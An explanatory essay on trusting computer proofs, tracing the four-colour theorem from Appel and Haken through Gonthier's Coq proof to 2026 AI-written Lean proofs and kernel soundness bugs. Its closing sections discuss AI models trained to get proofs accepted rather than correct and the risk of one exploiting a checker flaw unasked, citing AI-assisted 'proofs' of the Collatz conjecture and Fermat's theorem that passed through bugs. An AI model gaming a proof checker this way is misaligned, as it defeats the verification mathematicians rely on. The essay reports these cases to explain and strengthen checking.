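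The most thorough outside check came from a student in Aachen. In his thesis in electrical engineering and data processing, *Überprüfung des beweises für den Vierfarbensatz* ("Checking the proof of the four-colour theorem"), Schmidt (1982) used a computer to check the part of the proof that Appel and Haken had done by hand. His program, *Entladung* (German for "discharging"), had routines for merging patches of a map and finding reducible configurations inside them.

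Schmidt verified about 40 per cent of Part I in the one year he had for his thesis. Thomas says in his lecture slides *A New Proof of the Four-Color Theorem* that he knew of no mathematician who had verified the proof.

Schmidt found a mistake in the discharging procedure that took Haken two weeks to correct. Wilson otherwise mentions only a drawing error in one configuration and a few misprints, and he reports that nobody has ever found a significant error. Still, two weeks is a long time for one mistake, when the fifty mistakes that Laurel Appel left had taken five days altogether to correct. If the other 60 per cent of Part I had mistakes of this size at the same rate, there would be one or two more. Haken could probably have corrected those as well, but in 1982 nobody could be sure of that without checking the rest.

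By then there were rumours of a major error. In 1986 the editor of the *Mathematical Intelligencer* invited Appel and Haken to address them, and they replied with the article "The four color proof suffices". They wrote that the rumours seemed to come from a misreading of Schmidt's results, explained the error, and described their methods in some detail. They admitted that the 1977 papers were somewhat intimidating and that "few mathematicians have read them in any detail".

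Appel and Haken's 1989 book, *Every Planar Map is Four Colorable*, corrected all the known errors, gave more details of the proof and printed the microfiche pages. It has 741 pages, according to the bibliography at Celebratio Mathematica. The whole proof was now on paper, but checking it took as much work as before, and four years later Robertson's team still found it easier to work out their own proof than to check this one.

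### Tymoczko's argument

Philosophers instead asked whether mathematicians would know the four-colour theorem in the same way as other theorems, even if the computer's calculation was right.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, that they do not. He held that a proof must be convincing, that it must be possible to put it into formal logic, and that mathematicians must be able to *survey* it, which means going through it and checking it themselves. The four-colour proof, he thought, was not surveyable. His argument goes roughly like this:

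1. No mathematician has gone through the computer's calculations step by step, and none could.
2. Anyone who accepts the result therefore also relies on the claim that carefully written programs reliably give true answers.
3. That is a claim about equipment, and people can learn it only from experience.
4. So knowledge of the four-colour theorem rests partly on experience.

Tymoczko agreed that mathematicians knew the theorem, but he thought this knowledge was *empirical* rather than *a priori*, meaning that its justification depended on experience. He described the proof as a traditional one with a gap, which Appel and Haken had filled with the results of an experiment. He also imagined a supercomputer that reports a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, with a proof too long and complex for anyone to follow. He asked whether mathematicians would give up the axioms or decide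 that they did not trust computers that much.

Ebert (2016), in *Computerbeweise und ihr Einfluss auf die Philosophie der Mathematik*, describes the controversy that followed the proof. Some people wanted to give such results a new status, somewhere between a conjecture and a theorem.

Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. On his view, we shouldn't reject a proof because professors have trouble following it, since nobody rejects one because students do. Another reply is that mathematicians have always split problems into cases, and Appel and Haken just had more cases than usual. These replies show there is no sharp line between proofs people can survey and proofs they cannot. But a proof that takes a specialist a year to read is still very different from one that would take many lifetimes.

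Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko that the knowledge was empirical, but they thought mathematics had always been empirical in some sense.

Tyler Burge rejected the second step in 1998, and Duede and Davey think he was right. Burge compares the computer with memory. Partway through a long proof, a mathematician wonders whether she has already proved some lemma, remembers that she has, and carries on. She relies on the reasoning she remembers, without experimenting on her brain or adding a premise to her paper about how reliable her memory is. Burge holds that people are entitled to trust their memory in this way unless they have a reason not to. Trusting a thermometer is different because it involves more than reasoning.

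Burge argues that Appel and Haken's computer was like memory, because it took the same steps that they would have taken, only faster. If they had learned that it was malfunctioning, they would no longer have been justified in believing the theorem. But they could be justified without evidence that it was working. People had to test the machine and the program, and did. On Burge's view, those tests established that the computer could do this kind of reasoning, but were not steps in the proof.

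Tymoczko and Burge disagree about whether the computer's reliability is a premise of the argument or only something that would undermine the argument if it failed. This affects how to classify the knowledge, but makes little difference to how carefully one should check the proof. For Burge, the entitlement to trust the computer lapses when there are grounds for suspicion. There were grounds in 1976, because Shimamoto's proof had collapsed only five years earlier, when a second test contradicted Heesch's list. Burge's argument also covers only the computer's part of the work, so the 10,000 neighbourhoods that people examined by hand still needed careful checking.

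Duede (2025) adds in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* that a person could in principle have done the computer's part by hand. That part was testing whether configurations were reducible. Duede and Davey both describe it as checking that certain graphs are four-colourable, which is a much weaker property. Their argument still works because the reducibility test is just as mechanical. In practice, though, a single hard configuration could take years by hand.

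### When nobody understands the program

Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which configuration their program was testing, and how. Duede and Davey call such a program transparent, meaning that people know the procedure it follows and can see how the code carries it out. A trained neural network is opaque by this standard, because nobody can say what rules lead from its inputs to its outputs.

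Duede and Davey imagine a network that sorts graphs by whether they are four-colourable and has never made a mistake. Suppose it classifies all of Appel and Haken's graphs as four-colourable. Mathematicians would then have strong evidence from its track record, but not a priori knowledge. Burge takes the same view of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow.

An opaque system can still produce something that people can check. Researchers used a large language model to write programs that search for *cap sets*, which are sets of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. One of these programs found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Mathematicians verified the set directly, so it did not matter how the model had arrived at the program.

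Duede and Davey argue that a transparent proof checker can verify a proof that is too long for a person to read. If the checker accepts the proof, mathematicians know the theorem a priori, even if nobody understands the system that wrote the proof. If that system reports that it has a proof but cannot produce one, mathematicians can rely only on its track record.

### What a better checker could change

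The computer scientist John McCarthy responded to Appel and Haken's article in a draft *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (April 1986), writing that a more convincing proof "requires more use of the computer --- not less". He wanted a single run of a program, together with a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes. A proof-checking program would check this proof. He wanted the same treatment for reducibility and completeness. Nobody would have to prove anything about how Appel and Haken had come up with their list, because a bad list would fail the check.

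McCarthy's plan would address both reasons for doubting the proof. It would help most with the part done by hand, since people could already test reducibility with independent programs. But somebody would first have to put the argument behind thousands of drawings into a form a program could read, as Schmidt had begun to do.

The plan would not satisfy Tymoczko, because his four steps apply just as well to a proof checker. People also know from experience that a checker is reliable. Wide use on unrelated proofs makes a checker easier to trust than a program written for one theorem. Even so, if a checker accepted a proof of a contradiction in arithmetic, most mathematicians would first look for a bug in the checker.

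Checking the proof could not explain why the theorem was true. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the answer "appears as a kind of monstrous coincidence". Nobody could tell him why a complete list of reducible configurations exists, only that it does. Appel agreed that a clean and elegant proof would be nicer, but he and Haken had cared more about saving computer time than about shortening the list. He saw no sense in replacing twelve configurations that took five minutes with a single one that took two hours.

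The head of one mathematics department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He said that no first-rate mathematician would work on the problem now that they could no longer be the first to solve it, so a decent proof might be delayed indefinitely. A perfect proof checker would have made mathematicians even less likely to look for another proof, because doubt about the first was one of the few reasons left to do so.

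## What settled the doubt?

Doubt about the four-colour theorem went away in stages, each dealing with a different worry. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a new proof in which a program could check that the list of configurations was complete. Other people then read the team's programs or wrote their own versions, which made an unnoticed programming mistake much less likely. Finally, Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof in Coq covered both the computations and the written argument around them, so nobody had to trust a program written specially for the theorem.

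### A proof built to be checked

After giving up on the 1976 proof, Robertson and colleagues spent a year making their own, "mainly for our own peace of mind". They kept Appel and Haken's plan but used 633 configurations and only 32 discharging rules, down from 487.

The new rules also removed the worst complication in the old proof, which was that configurations could wrap around the map and meet themselves. Heesch had conjectured that a reducible configuration can always be found within two steps of a positively charged vertex, and the 1997 rules confirm this.

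The team found shorter complete lists, of 591 and 609 configurations, by allowing more powerful reducibility tests, but rejected both. The test behind the list of 591 took too much computing time. The list of 609 relied on general C-reducibility. The team wanted to check by hand that no edge ended up joining a vertex to itself, which seemed to them "too dangerous and complicated" in the general case. With their limit of four edges, a single short lemma covered it. This made their list 24 configurations longer than the list of 609, which added very little computing time.

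They also considered that their paper's drawings of the 633 configurations might not match the file the programs read. They suggest treating the file as the official list and the drawings as illustrations. Checking one lemma by hand means looking through the drawings, so they also had the programs check that lemma on the file.

### Thirteen thousand lines for a program to read

For vertices of degree seven to eleven, the cases they left to a computer, the team wrote proof scripts, about 13,000 lines altogether.

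Each script starts with a central vertex, the *hub*. The only assumption about the vertices around it is that their degrees are at least five. The script then splits into cases. For example, one line might split on whether a particular neighbour of the hub has degree five or degree six or more. Either case can split again. A branch ends when the script can show that either a listed configuration is nearby or the hub's final charge is not positive.

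Some branches end because they are mirror images or rotations of a case the script has already handled. Others end because the known degrees force a listed configuration to appear. For example, suppose the hub has seven neighbours, the first and fifth have degree five, and the three between them have degree at most six. Then one of a few listed configurations must be present, whatever the other degrees are.

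The remaining branches need some arithmetic. A hub of degree *k* starts with a charge of 10 × (6 − *k*), so it ends up positive only if it receives more than 10 × (*k* − 6) units from its neighbours, net of what it sends them. The script lists pairs of neighbours so that each neighbour appears exactly twice. The program works out the most that each pair could send, adds up these limits and halves the total. Suppose the hub has degree seven and no pair can send more than 3 units. The limits for the seven pairs then add up to at most 21, and half of that is 10½. Charge moves in whole units, so the hub receives at most 10. It started with −10, so it cannot become positive. Pairs give a tighter limit than single neighbours because the degrees that let one neighbour send a lot often restrict what another can send.

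A script like this is a certificate. Finding the right splits and pairs is hard, but a fairly simple program can confirm that every branch is finished and every ending is justified. This check took about 20 minutes on a 1990s workstation, and the reducibility tests took about three hours. A person could also check any single line, but Thomas admits that checking all of them would take more persistence and determination than he and his co-authors had.

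According to *Accepted proofs* (2023), a strong mathematician in the field could spend a day or two on the 1997 argument and be convinced that it covered every case. This may well be how many people came to accept the proof, but Robertson and colleagues thought that checking the completeness argument by hand would take a few months. Steinberger (2010), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, expected it to be about as tedious as checking Appel and Haken's. The new proof still had a great deal to check, but a computer could now do most of it.

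### Who checked the programs

The theorem now depended on two C programs, one for reducibility and one for completeness. Thomas told doubtful readers that they could either study these programs or write their own. Three people took him up on it:

| Person | Connection to the proof | What he checked |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Fowler | Student of Thomas | Reducibility |
| Christopher Carl Heckman | Student of Thomas | Completeness, with his own program in Pascal |
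| Gašper Fijavž | Student of Bojan Mohar, a referee of the paper | Both parts, with his own programs in Pascal |

Fowler seems to have worked from the team's own program. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997), in *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem*, thank him for reading the program and their description of how it works. He then extended the computation and proved a stronger theorem, that every internally 6-connected triangulation has at least two different four-colourings.

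Fijavž's check is the best evidence of the three. He wasn't a student of anyone on the team, he redid both parts in a different language, and he ran his programs on two computers with different processors. His results agreed with the team's. A bug could have gone undetected only if two programmers had made mistakes with the same effect.

Reducibility was the easier part to believe. Other mathematicians had been running such tests for years, so the team could compare some of their program's numbers with earlier results. The completeness check used a new method, so they had nothing to compare it with. Thomas says this is why they wrote that part as a script.

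He also concedes that nobody had proved the compiler correct or the hardware infallible, but he considers a machine error that came out the same on every computer far less likely than a human error in the same amount of case-checking. That is surely right, but it leaves out programming errors, which are more likely than machine errors. Gonthier points out that running the same code again is weak evidence because it cannot reveal them. Fijavž's and Heckman's separate programs answered that objection well.

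Even if the programs are perfect, someone still has to show on paper that the theorem follows from what they compute. Robertson and colleagues left out parts of this argument, including a result they call a "folklore" theorem with a straightforward but lengthy proof. Roughly, it guarantees that when a configuration appears in a map, the vertices around it form the expected ring, except that two places on the ring may be the same vertex. Probably no one doubted this result, but no one publicly pointed out the error in Kempe's last step for eleven years either.

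### Running the cases inside Coq

Gonthier came across the 1997 proof while looking for a programming project for students. He tried its reducibility test in Coq to see how fast it would run, and over several years the experiment grew into a formal proof of the whole theorem.

The proof depends on an unusual feature of Coq. Its logical language includes a small programming language, and the kernel can run programs written in it while checking a proof. For example, the kernel can compute 2 + 2, so it treats "2 + 2 = 4" as the same statement as "4 = 4", which needs no further argument because everything equals itself. Gonthier calls this *computational reflection*.

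He used it to prove that the configurations are reducible:

1. He wrote a program in Coq's language, `check_reducible`, that takes a description of a configuration and returns true or false.
2. He wrote a separate mathematical definition of what it means for a configuration to be reducible.
3. He proved that whenever the program returns true, the configuration meets the definition.
4. For each of the 633 configurations, he had the kernel run the program. If the answer is true, the theorem from step 3 shows that the configuration is reducible.

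The C programs lacked step 3. A C program can print "reducible", but a person has to read the code to decide whether to trust that output. Gonthier's program comes with a proof, checked by the same kernel, that any configuration it reports as reducible is reducible.

Step 4 keeps the proof to a manageable length. The proof for one configuration with a ring of 14 takes two logical steps instead of 20 million written-out cases, and 137 of the 633 configurations have rings of that size. The kernel still has to do the computation every time it checks the proof. Coq took an hour for this one configuration and three days for the whole theorem.

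Gonthier's program was slow partly because Coq's language lacks much of what makes C fast, such as arrays and the processor's own integer arithmetic. He explains that Coq's designers left these features out so that every expression has a single, definite meaning. He made up some of the speed by using cleverer algorithms than the 1997 team had. That team had kept its programs simple so that people could review them, but Gonthier could use complicated code because Coq checked the proof that it was correct.

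To check completeness, Gonthier kept the 1997 scripts and added five commands to Coq so that it could run them. Programs that he had proved correct in the same way checked the end of each branch. The paper arguments for degrees five and six relied on pictures, so he replaced them with his own scripts. The script for degree six is 640 lines long.

He still had to debug programs that he had already proved correct. There were off-by-one errors, misspelled constants and clerical errors in his copy of the discharging rules. His proofs had not ruled these out because they guaranteed only that an answer of "true" could be trusted, and a program that always answers "false" also meets that guarantee. The errors made some checks fail that should have succeeded, so he had to fix them before the proof would go through.

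None of these slips could have led Coq to accept a false theorem. Even a mistyped discharging rule conserves charge, so the worst result is a case with no listed configuration in it. The slips were all in Gonthier's own code, not in the 1997 proof.

### The obvious parts took longest

Gonthier finished the reducibility part in a few months of part-time work. The graph theory took a few years, mostly because of facts that mathematicians would never bother to prove. On paper one can point to the inside of a loop or the next edge on the left, but Coq needs a definition of each.

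He therefore replaced drawings with *hypermaps*. A hypermap has a marker, called a *dart*, in every corner of every region, and three functions that move between darts. The function *f* goes to the next corner of the same region, *n* goes to the next corner around the same meeting point, and *e* goes across an edge. Applying *f*, then *n*, then *e* always leads back to the starting dart.

Repeating any one of the functions also leads back to the start eventually, so each function divides the darts into cycles. The cycles of *f* correspond to regions, those of *n* to meeting points and those of *e* to edges. If F, N and E are the numbers of these cycles, D is the number of darts and C is the number of separate pieces, Gonthier calls a hypermap *planar* when

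E + N + F = D + 2C

In an ordinary map that is in one piece, C is 1 and each edge has two darts, so D = 2E. The equation then becomes N − E + F = 2, which is Euler's formula. Gonthier could therefore define a flat map without mentioning a plane, and a program can test whether a map is flat by counting.

Gonthier also had to deal with the "folklore" theorem. The 1997 program looked for a possible match between a configuration and part of the map, then rechecked it in several ways. Gonthier found a simpler test that compares the numbers of sides of the regions along a branching path through the configuration. He proved that if these numbers agree, the whole configuration, including its ring, is in the map. The proof filled a gap in the published argument, and the test made his program simpler.

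### Making the proof longer so that people could read less

By this point Coq had accepted a proof that four colours are enough for every planar hypermap without *bridges*, which are edges with the same region on both sides. A sceptic would still have had to read the definitions of hypermaps, cycle counts and planarity to decide whether this was really the four-colour theorem. Gonthier puts those definitions at about 5,000 lines of "sometimes arcane combinatorics".

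Gonthier had planned to connect hypermaps to ordinary maps with an informal argument, but while writing the first draft of his report he realised that he could prove the connection in Coq too. He approximates each region with a polygon made of small grid squares, chosen so that regions that share a border still share one, and turns the polygons into a hypermap. A four-colouring of the hypermap then gives a four-colouring of the original map.

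The final theorem is about regions of the plane, so a reader has to inspect only the lines on maps and real numbers, about 230 in all (about 140 by Gonthier's count in a later article), and can skip the rest, including the 5,000 lines of combinatorics. Adding one more stage to the proof made it longer but left people with much less to take on trust.

The lines about the real numbers are a list of axioms. If those axioms contradicted one another, no number system would satisfy them, and a theorem about every such system would be true only because there were none. Gonthier also constructed a number system that satisfies the axioms and proved that it is essentially the only one. Coq checked both the construction and the proof, so readers don't need to check the construction themselves.

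Many graph theorists were unimpressed at first. When the journalist Dana Mackenzie contacted several for a 2005 article in *Science*, all of them either had not heard of Gonthier's work or remained sceptical. One of them, Bojan Mohar, whose student had re-programmed the 1997 proof, had no serious doubts about the computers but said he could not confirm that Gonthier had translated the human proof correctly.

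Mohar's worry makes more sense for the 1997 programs than for Coq. If Gonthier had mistranslated a step, either Coq would have rejected the result or he would have found a different valid proof of the same theorem. Only the formal statement has to match what people mean by the four-colour theorem.

Others asked why they should trust Coq itself. Gonthier answered that the program had been in development for 20 years, had about 100 active users, was open to inspection and ran on several kinds of computer.

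By Gonthier's account, the 1997 proof and Appel and Haken's 1989 book had already cleared up most doubts about whether the theorem was true, so few people needed his Coq proof to persuade them. His proof mattered because it removed what he saw as the two weakest links in the earlier proofs. People had checked by hand both the written arguments and whether the special programs did what those arguments required.

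### Coq did not check the 1976 proof

Gonthier took his 633 configurations, 32 rules and scripts from the 1997 proof, although people sometimes describe his work as a computer verification of Appel and Haken's proof. Coq confirmed the theorem that Appel and Haken had announced, but it did not check whether their own list of configurations was complete or whether every configuration on it was reducible.

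Schmidt checked only part of Appel and Haken's proof. In 2010 Steinberger described the job of checking its discharging rules as immense and wrote that "apparently, no full independent check has ever been made". There is now little reason to make one, except as history, because the theorem has a formal proof and an error in Appel and Haken's proof would not cast doubt on it.

Steinberger's new proof uses 42 rules and 2,822 configurations, with ring sizes of up to 16. All the configurations are D-reducible, so none needs the check for edges that join a vertex to itself, which more than half of the configurations in the 1997 proof had needed.

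Steinberger had to write very little software. He put his own configurations, rules and scripts into the 1997 programs, changed one line in the reducibility program and made some very minor changes to the other. Anyone who trusted the old programs could accept his proof with little extra effort. But his proof did not test those programs independently, because a bug in the shared code could affect both proofs. He thought that his proof could be formalised too, because it has the same structure as the 1997 proof.

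### When the referees gave up

In 1998 Thomas Hales of the University of Michigan announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way grocers usually stack oranges. *Accepted proofs* explains that Hales's proof, like the four-colour proofs, reduces a minimal counterexample to a finite set of arrangements that a computer can examine.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to 12 referees. After four years they reported that they were "99 percent" certain it was correct, but could not vouch for the computer calculations. Hales decided to produce a formal proof, and taught himself to use the proof assistant HOL Light. In 2005, according to *Science*, he expected the work to take about seven more years. He and his collaborators finished in 2014, using HOL Light and another proof assistant, Isabelle.

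Most of the doubt about the four-colour theorem had gone before Gonthier finished his formal proof, because by then there was a simpler proof and other people had written their own programs to check it. Hales turned to a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture because expert readers had tried for years to certify his original proof and could not.

### Back to ordinary programs in 2026

Not every later computer proof about map colouring is formal. The proof behind the faster colouring method of Inoue, Mohar and colleagues relies on ordinary C++ programs and needs much more computation than earlier proofs did.

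The programs have to show that every relevant neighbourhood contains at least one of the roughly 8,200 configurations on the list. There are more than 2¹⁰⁰ neighbourhoods, or about 10³⁰, which is far too many to examine separately, so the programs analyse them in groups and adjust the groups as they go. A group has to be narrow enough to analyse efficiently, but if the groups are too narrow there are too many of them. The authors used the same code to build the list. Whenever it reported a neighbourhood that contained no listed configuration, they had to find another configuration to add, and they stopped when it reported no more.

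The paper describes each algorithm and proves that it performs the required check, as a normal mathematics paper would. It also gives detailed pseudocode, which describes the program's steps independently of any programming language. A reader can compare the pseudocode with the C++ without following the mathematics, and anyone can download and run the code. The authors also asked Google's Gemini to check the paper and the code, but they say this does not guarantee correctness.

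They give three reasons for not providing a formal proof. A proof assistant would need an accepted formal account of C++ and the libraries they use. They also need a language as fast as C++, because the computation is much bigger than Gonthier's. And they want people to read and understand the proof, using a computer only to run the programs.

The lack of a formal account of C++ doesn't rule out a formal proof, since Gonthier wrote new programs inside Coq rather than verifying the 1997 team's C programs. Speed is a more serious obstacle. Coq took three days to check a proof that the C programs had checked in three hours on computers ten years older, and the 2026 checks already take a couple of hours on 256 cores. The C++ programs might get around this by writing out certificates, like the 1997 scripts, for a smaller verified program to check, but those certificates could be enormous. Wanting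 a readable proof is no reason to go without a formal one, since a paper can have both.

A mistake would also do less harm here than in 1976. The four-colour theorem already has a formal proof, so an error would put only the new results in doubt. When the algorithm colours a map, a simple program can check the colouring edge by edge. If the list were missing a case, the algorithm might fail to colour some map, but the check would detect any incorrect colouring.

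For the three proofs that the four-colour theorem itself has rested on, this is what a person had to trust at each date:

| | 1976 | 1997 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The list is complete** | Work by hand with 487 rules and about 10,000 neighbourhoods | Short arguments on paper, and a program that reads about 13,000 lines of script | Nothing beyond Coq |
| **Every configuration is reducible** | Programs written for this proof | Published C programs, with Fijavž's separate versions as a check | Nothing beyond Coq |
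| **The theorem follows from these two parts** | The authors and referees | The authors and referees, with some proofs left out | Nothing beyond Coq |
| **The statement means what people think** | The usual understanding of maps and graphs | The usual understanding of maps and graphs | About 230 lines of definitions and axioms |
| **Software and hardware** | The computers that ran the tests | Compilers and several kinds of computer | Coq, the compiler that built it, the operating system and the processor |

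## Can a proof checker be trusted when an AI writes the proof?

Gonthier wanted his proof to be right, and people who doubted Coq worried about accidental errors. In 2026, AI models take a few weeks to write formal proofs hundreds of times as long as his, and nobody reads them in full. Developers may also have trained a model to get its proofs accepted, which is not quite the same as getting them right. If the checker has a flaw, such a model might find it.

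### Trusting the checker instead of the author

If a reliable program checks every step of a proof and accepts it, the proof is valid whoever wrote it, even if the author is careless, dishonest or impossible to understand. This is useful because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The scripts in the 1997 four-colour proof were already checked this way.

A much larger certificate comes from a 2016 result about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers a, b and c, such as 3, 4 and 5, with a² + b² = c². Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that every whole number from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

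The first half is easy to confirm, because a short program can check every triple in the colouring they give of the numbers up to 7,824. The second half requires all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings of the numbers up to 7,825 to fail. Their search program ruled these out in large groups, which took about two days on 800 processors. Because the program could have had a bug, it also wrote out a certificate of about 200 terabytes.

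Each line of the certificate adds a restriction that any acceptable colouring must satisfy. One might be that 3 and 4 cannot both be red while 12 and 13 are both blue. To check it, a program assumes the restriction is broken and follows the consequences. If 3 and 4 are red, the triple 3, 4, 5 forces 5 to be blue. But then the triple 5, 12, 13 is all blue, which is not allowed, so the restriction is correct. The certificate ends with a contradiction, which means that no acceptable colouring exists.

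The search program needed clever rules for deciding which cases to try first. The checker doesn't need these rules, so a mistake in them could waste time but not produce a false theorem. Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later confirmed the result with a checker they had proved correct in Coq.

### Thirteen million lines

AI models now write proofs of this kind for theorems that need far more than a search through cases. On 7 August 2026, a small team at Anthropic started a group of Claude agents on proving Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and the agents finished on 17 August. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. People sometimes told the agents what to do first, but the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Reading the proof at one line every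 five seconds, forty hours a week, would take about nine years.

The agents made many mistakes. One agent approved a lemma because it thought it could cancel a map from both sides of an equation. When another agent objected, the first found that it had cancelled on the wrong side and that the lemma was false. Another false lemma passed one review and was caught only when a different agent computed a case that the reviewer had argued about without computing. These mistakes wasted time, but none could have ended up in the finished theorem, because a false lemma has no valid proof.

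Human proofs don't have this protection. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of the same theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took Wiles a year to repair, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts.

Even with a kernel, the final check of the Claude proof took some care. The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which checked each theorem separately and assumed the ones it depended on, so a "proved" mark did not rule out, for example, two theorems that each depended on the other. When a member of the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalised, a Claude agent replied that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

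The team then recompiled everything outside the platform as a single project. That build fails if the theorem depends on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. They also ran two tools written by other people, and both accepted the proof. One, comparator, checks that the theorem matches the one in a short reference file and replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel. The other, nanoda, is a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust.

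Few people can repeat these checks. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to formalise the theorem by hand, writes on Xena that he tried to compile the proof on his own machine. He used a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files, but the machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A full build on a machine that size takes almost six hours.

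An even longer proof followed in October. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that produced a Lean version in 24 days, as Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes. They also found a problem in a published argument for one of the main steps, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their proof uses a different argument for that step.

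The line counts below come from different proof assistants, so they are only roughly comparable. The figures for the Kepler conjecture are from Hales (2026), *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

| Theorem | Formal proof finished | Lines | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 2005 | About 60,000 | Several years, mostly by Gonthier |
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | About 500,000 | About 20 work-years by Hales and his collaborators |
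| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2026 | About 13 million | 11 days, by Claude agents |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 2026 | About 43.1 million | 24 days, by AI agents under Axiom's staff |

### The invalid proof that passed two checkers

A few weeks before the Fermat proof, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid AI-assisted proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Nobody has found a counterexample.

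On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator and chief architect, explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

The proof exploited a soundness bug in the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition. Because anything follows from a contradiction, the bug could be used to prove any statement. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after his report and released a corrected version the same day.

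The bug was in the kernel's code for a complicated way of defining new data types. The code skipped a check on one part of the definition. De Moura stresses that the rules of Lean's logic were sound and that the kernel had failed to apply one of them. Someone writing an ordinary proof would not have run into the bug, because the part of Lean that translates users' files for the kernel makes the check that the kernel skipped. But a Lean file can also contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and such a program can send a definition straight to the kernel.

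Some people suggested restricting these programs. De Moura thinks this is misguided because an attacker can bypass the translator in other ways, such as by writing Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject bad definitions without help from any other part of Lean.

Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but its old version had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before the report on Lean. The part of the proof that Lean's kernel never inspected was written so that the old nanoda would accept it too. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report on nanoda.

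An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof even before anyone fixed Lean. The lesson is to use a second checker and keep both current, as *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's release note for the fix, also advises. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for handling these definitions was ported from the official code.

### What the bug hunts found

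The Collatz bug was Lean's second kernel soundness bug within a week. The developers had fixed the first on 22 July, after Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit that first bug, an attacker needed to run a program in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) points out that such an attacker already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect the recommended procedure for suspect proofs, which uses comparator.

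After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean team search the kernel for programming mistakes, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The search found several more. Nanoda had caught every one, and the developers fixed them all. De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August.

Rocq, formerly Coq, has had soundness bugs too. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says that a number of them came from the kernel's handling of recursive functions, which refer to themselves in their own definition. Years of ordinary use, such as the 20 years Gonthier could cite in Coq's favour in 2005, are weak evidence against bugs that only an unusual input can trigger.

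Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a different sort of problem, which the security company found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Its engineers produced a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove the theorem. The kernel was working correctly, but Lean has a shortcut that compiles a program to machine code, runs it, and takes the answer as an axiom. For one text-handling function, the compiled code gave a different answer from the function's logical definition, which was enough to derive a contradiction.

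Gonthier's proof also relied on running programs, but the kernel ran them itself. Lean's shortcut means that the whole compiler must be trusted too. Its use can be detected, because Lean can list the axioms any theorem depends on, and the list for this one had an extra entry. Anthropic's build of the Fermat proof would have failed on a proof like this, because it allowed only the three standard axioms.

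All these cases involved people who were looking for bugs or had asked an AI to help them. It would be worse if an AI model asked for an honest proof exploited a bug because that was easier. Breitner, who develops Lean and is well placed to hear of such cases, wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made it look that way. Still, a model that can find a kernel bug on request has the skill to do it unasked, so it makes sense to fix the kernels before relying on the models' good behaviour.

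### Two checkers and one in ten thousand

Suppose two checkers each accept one bad proof in 100. If their failures are independent, the chance that both accept the same bad proof is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. This is why a second checker is appealing, and why Fijavž's separate programs for the 1997 proof were too.

However, multiplying the two failure rates is only right if the failures are independent. In general, the chance that both checkers fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails *when the first has failed*. If the second accepts half of the bad proofs that get past the first, both fail one time in 200, which is fifty times as often as if the failures were independent.

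John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and the researchers ran all of them on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but several versions failed on the same input much more often than if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, and programmers working separately can make mistakes on the same ones.

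Lean's checkers have the same weakness. The shared bug in lean4lean came from copied code, but programmers who copy nothing still have to implement the same rules. Breitner thinks the type definitions behind the Collatz bug are a likely place for bugs because the bookkeeping is messy, and anyone who writes a checker has to deal with it.

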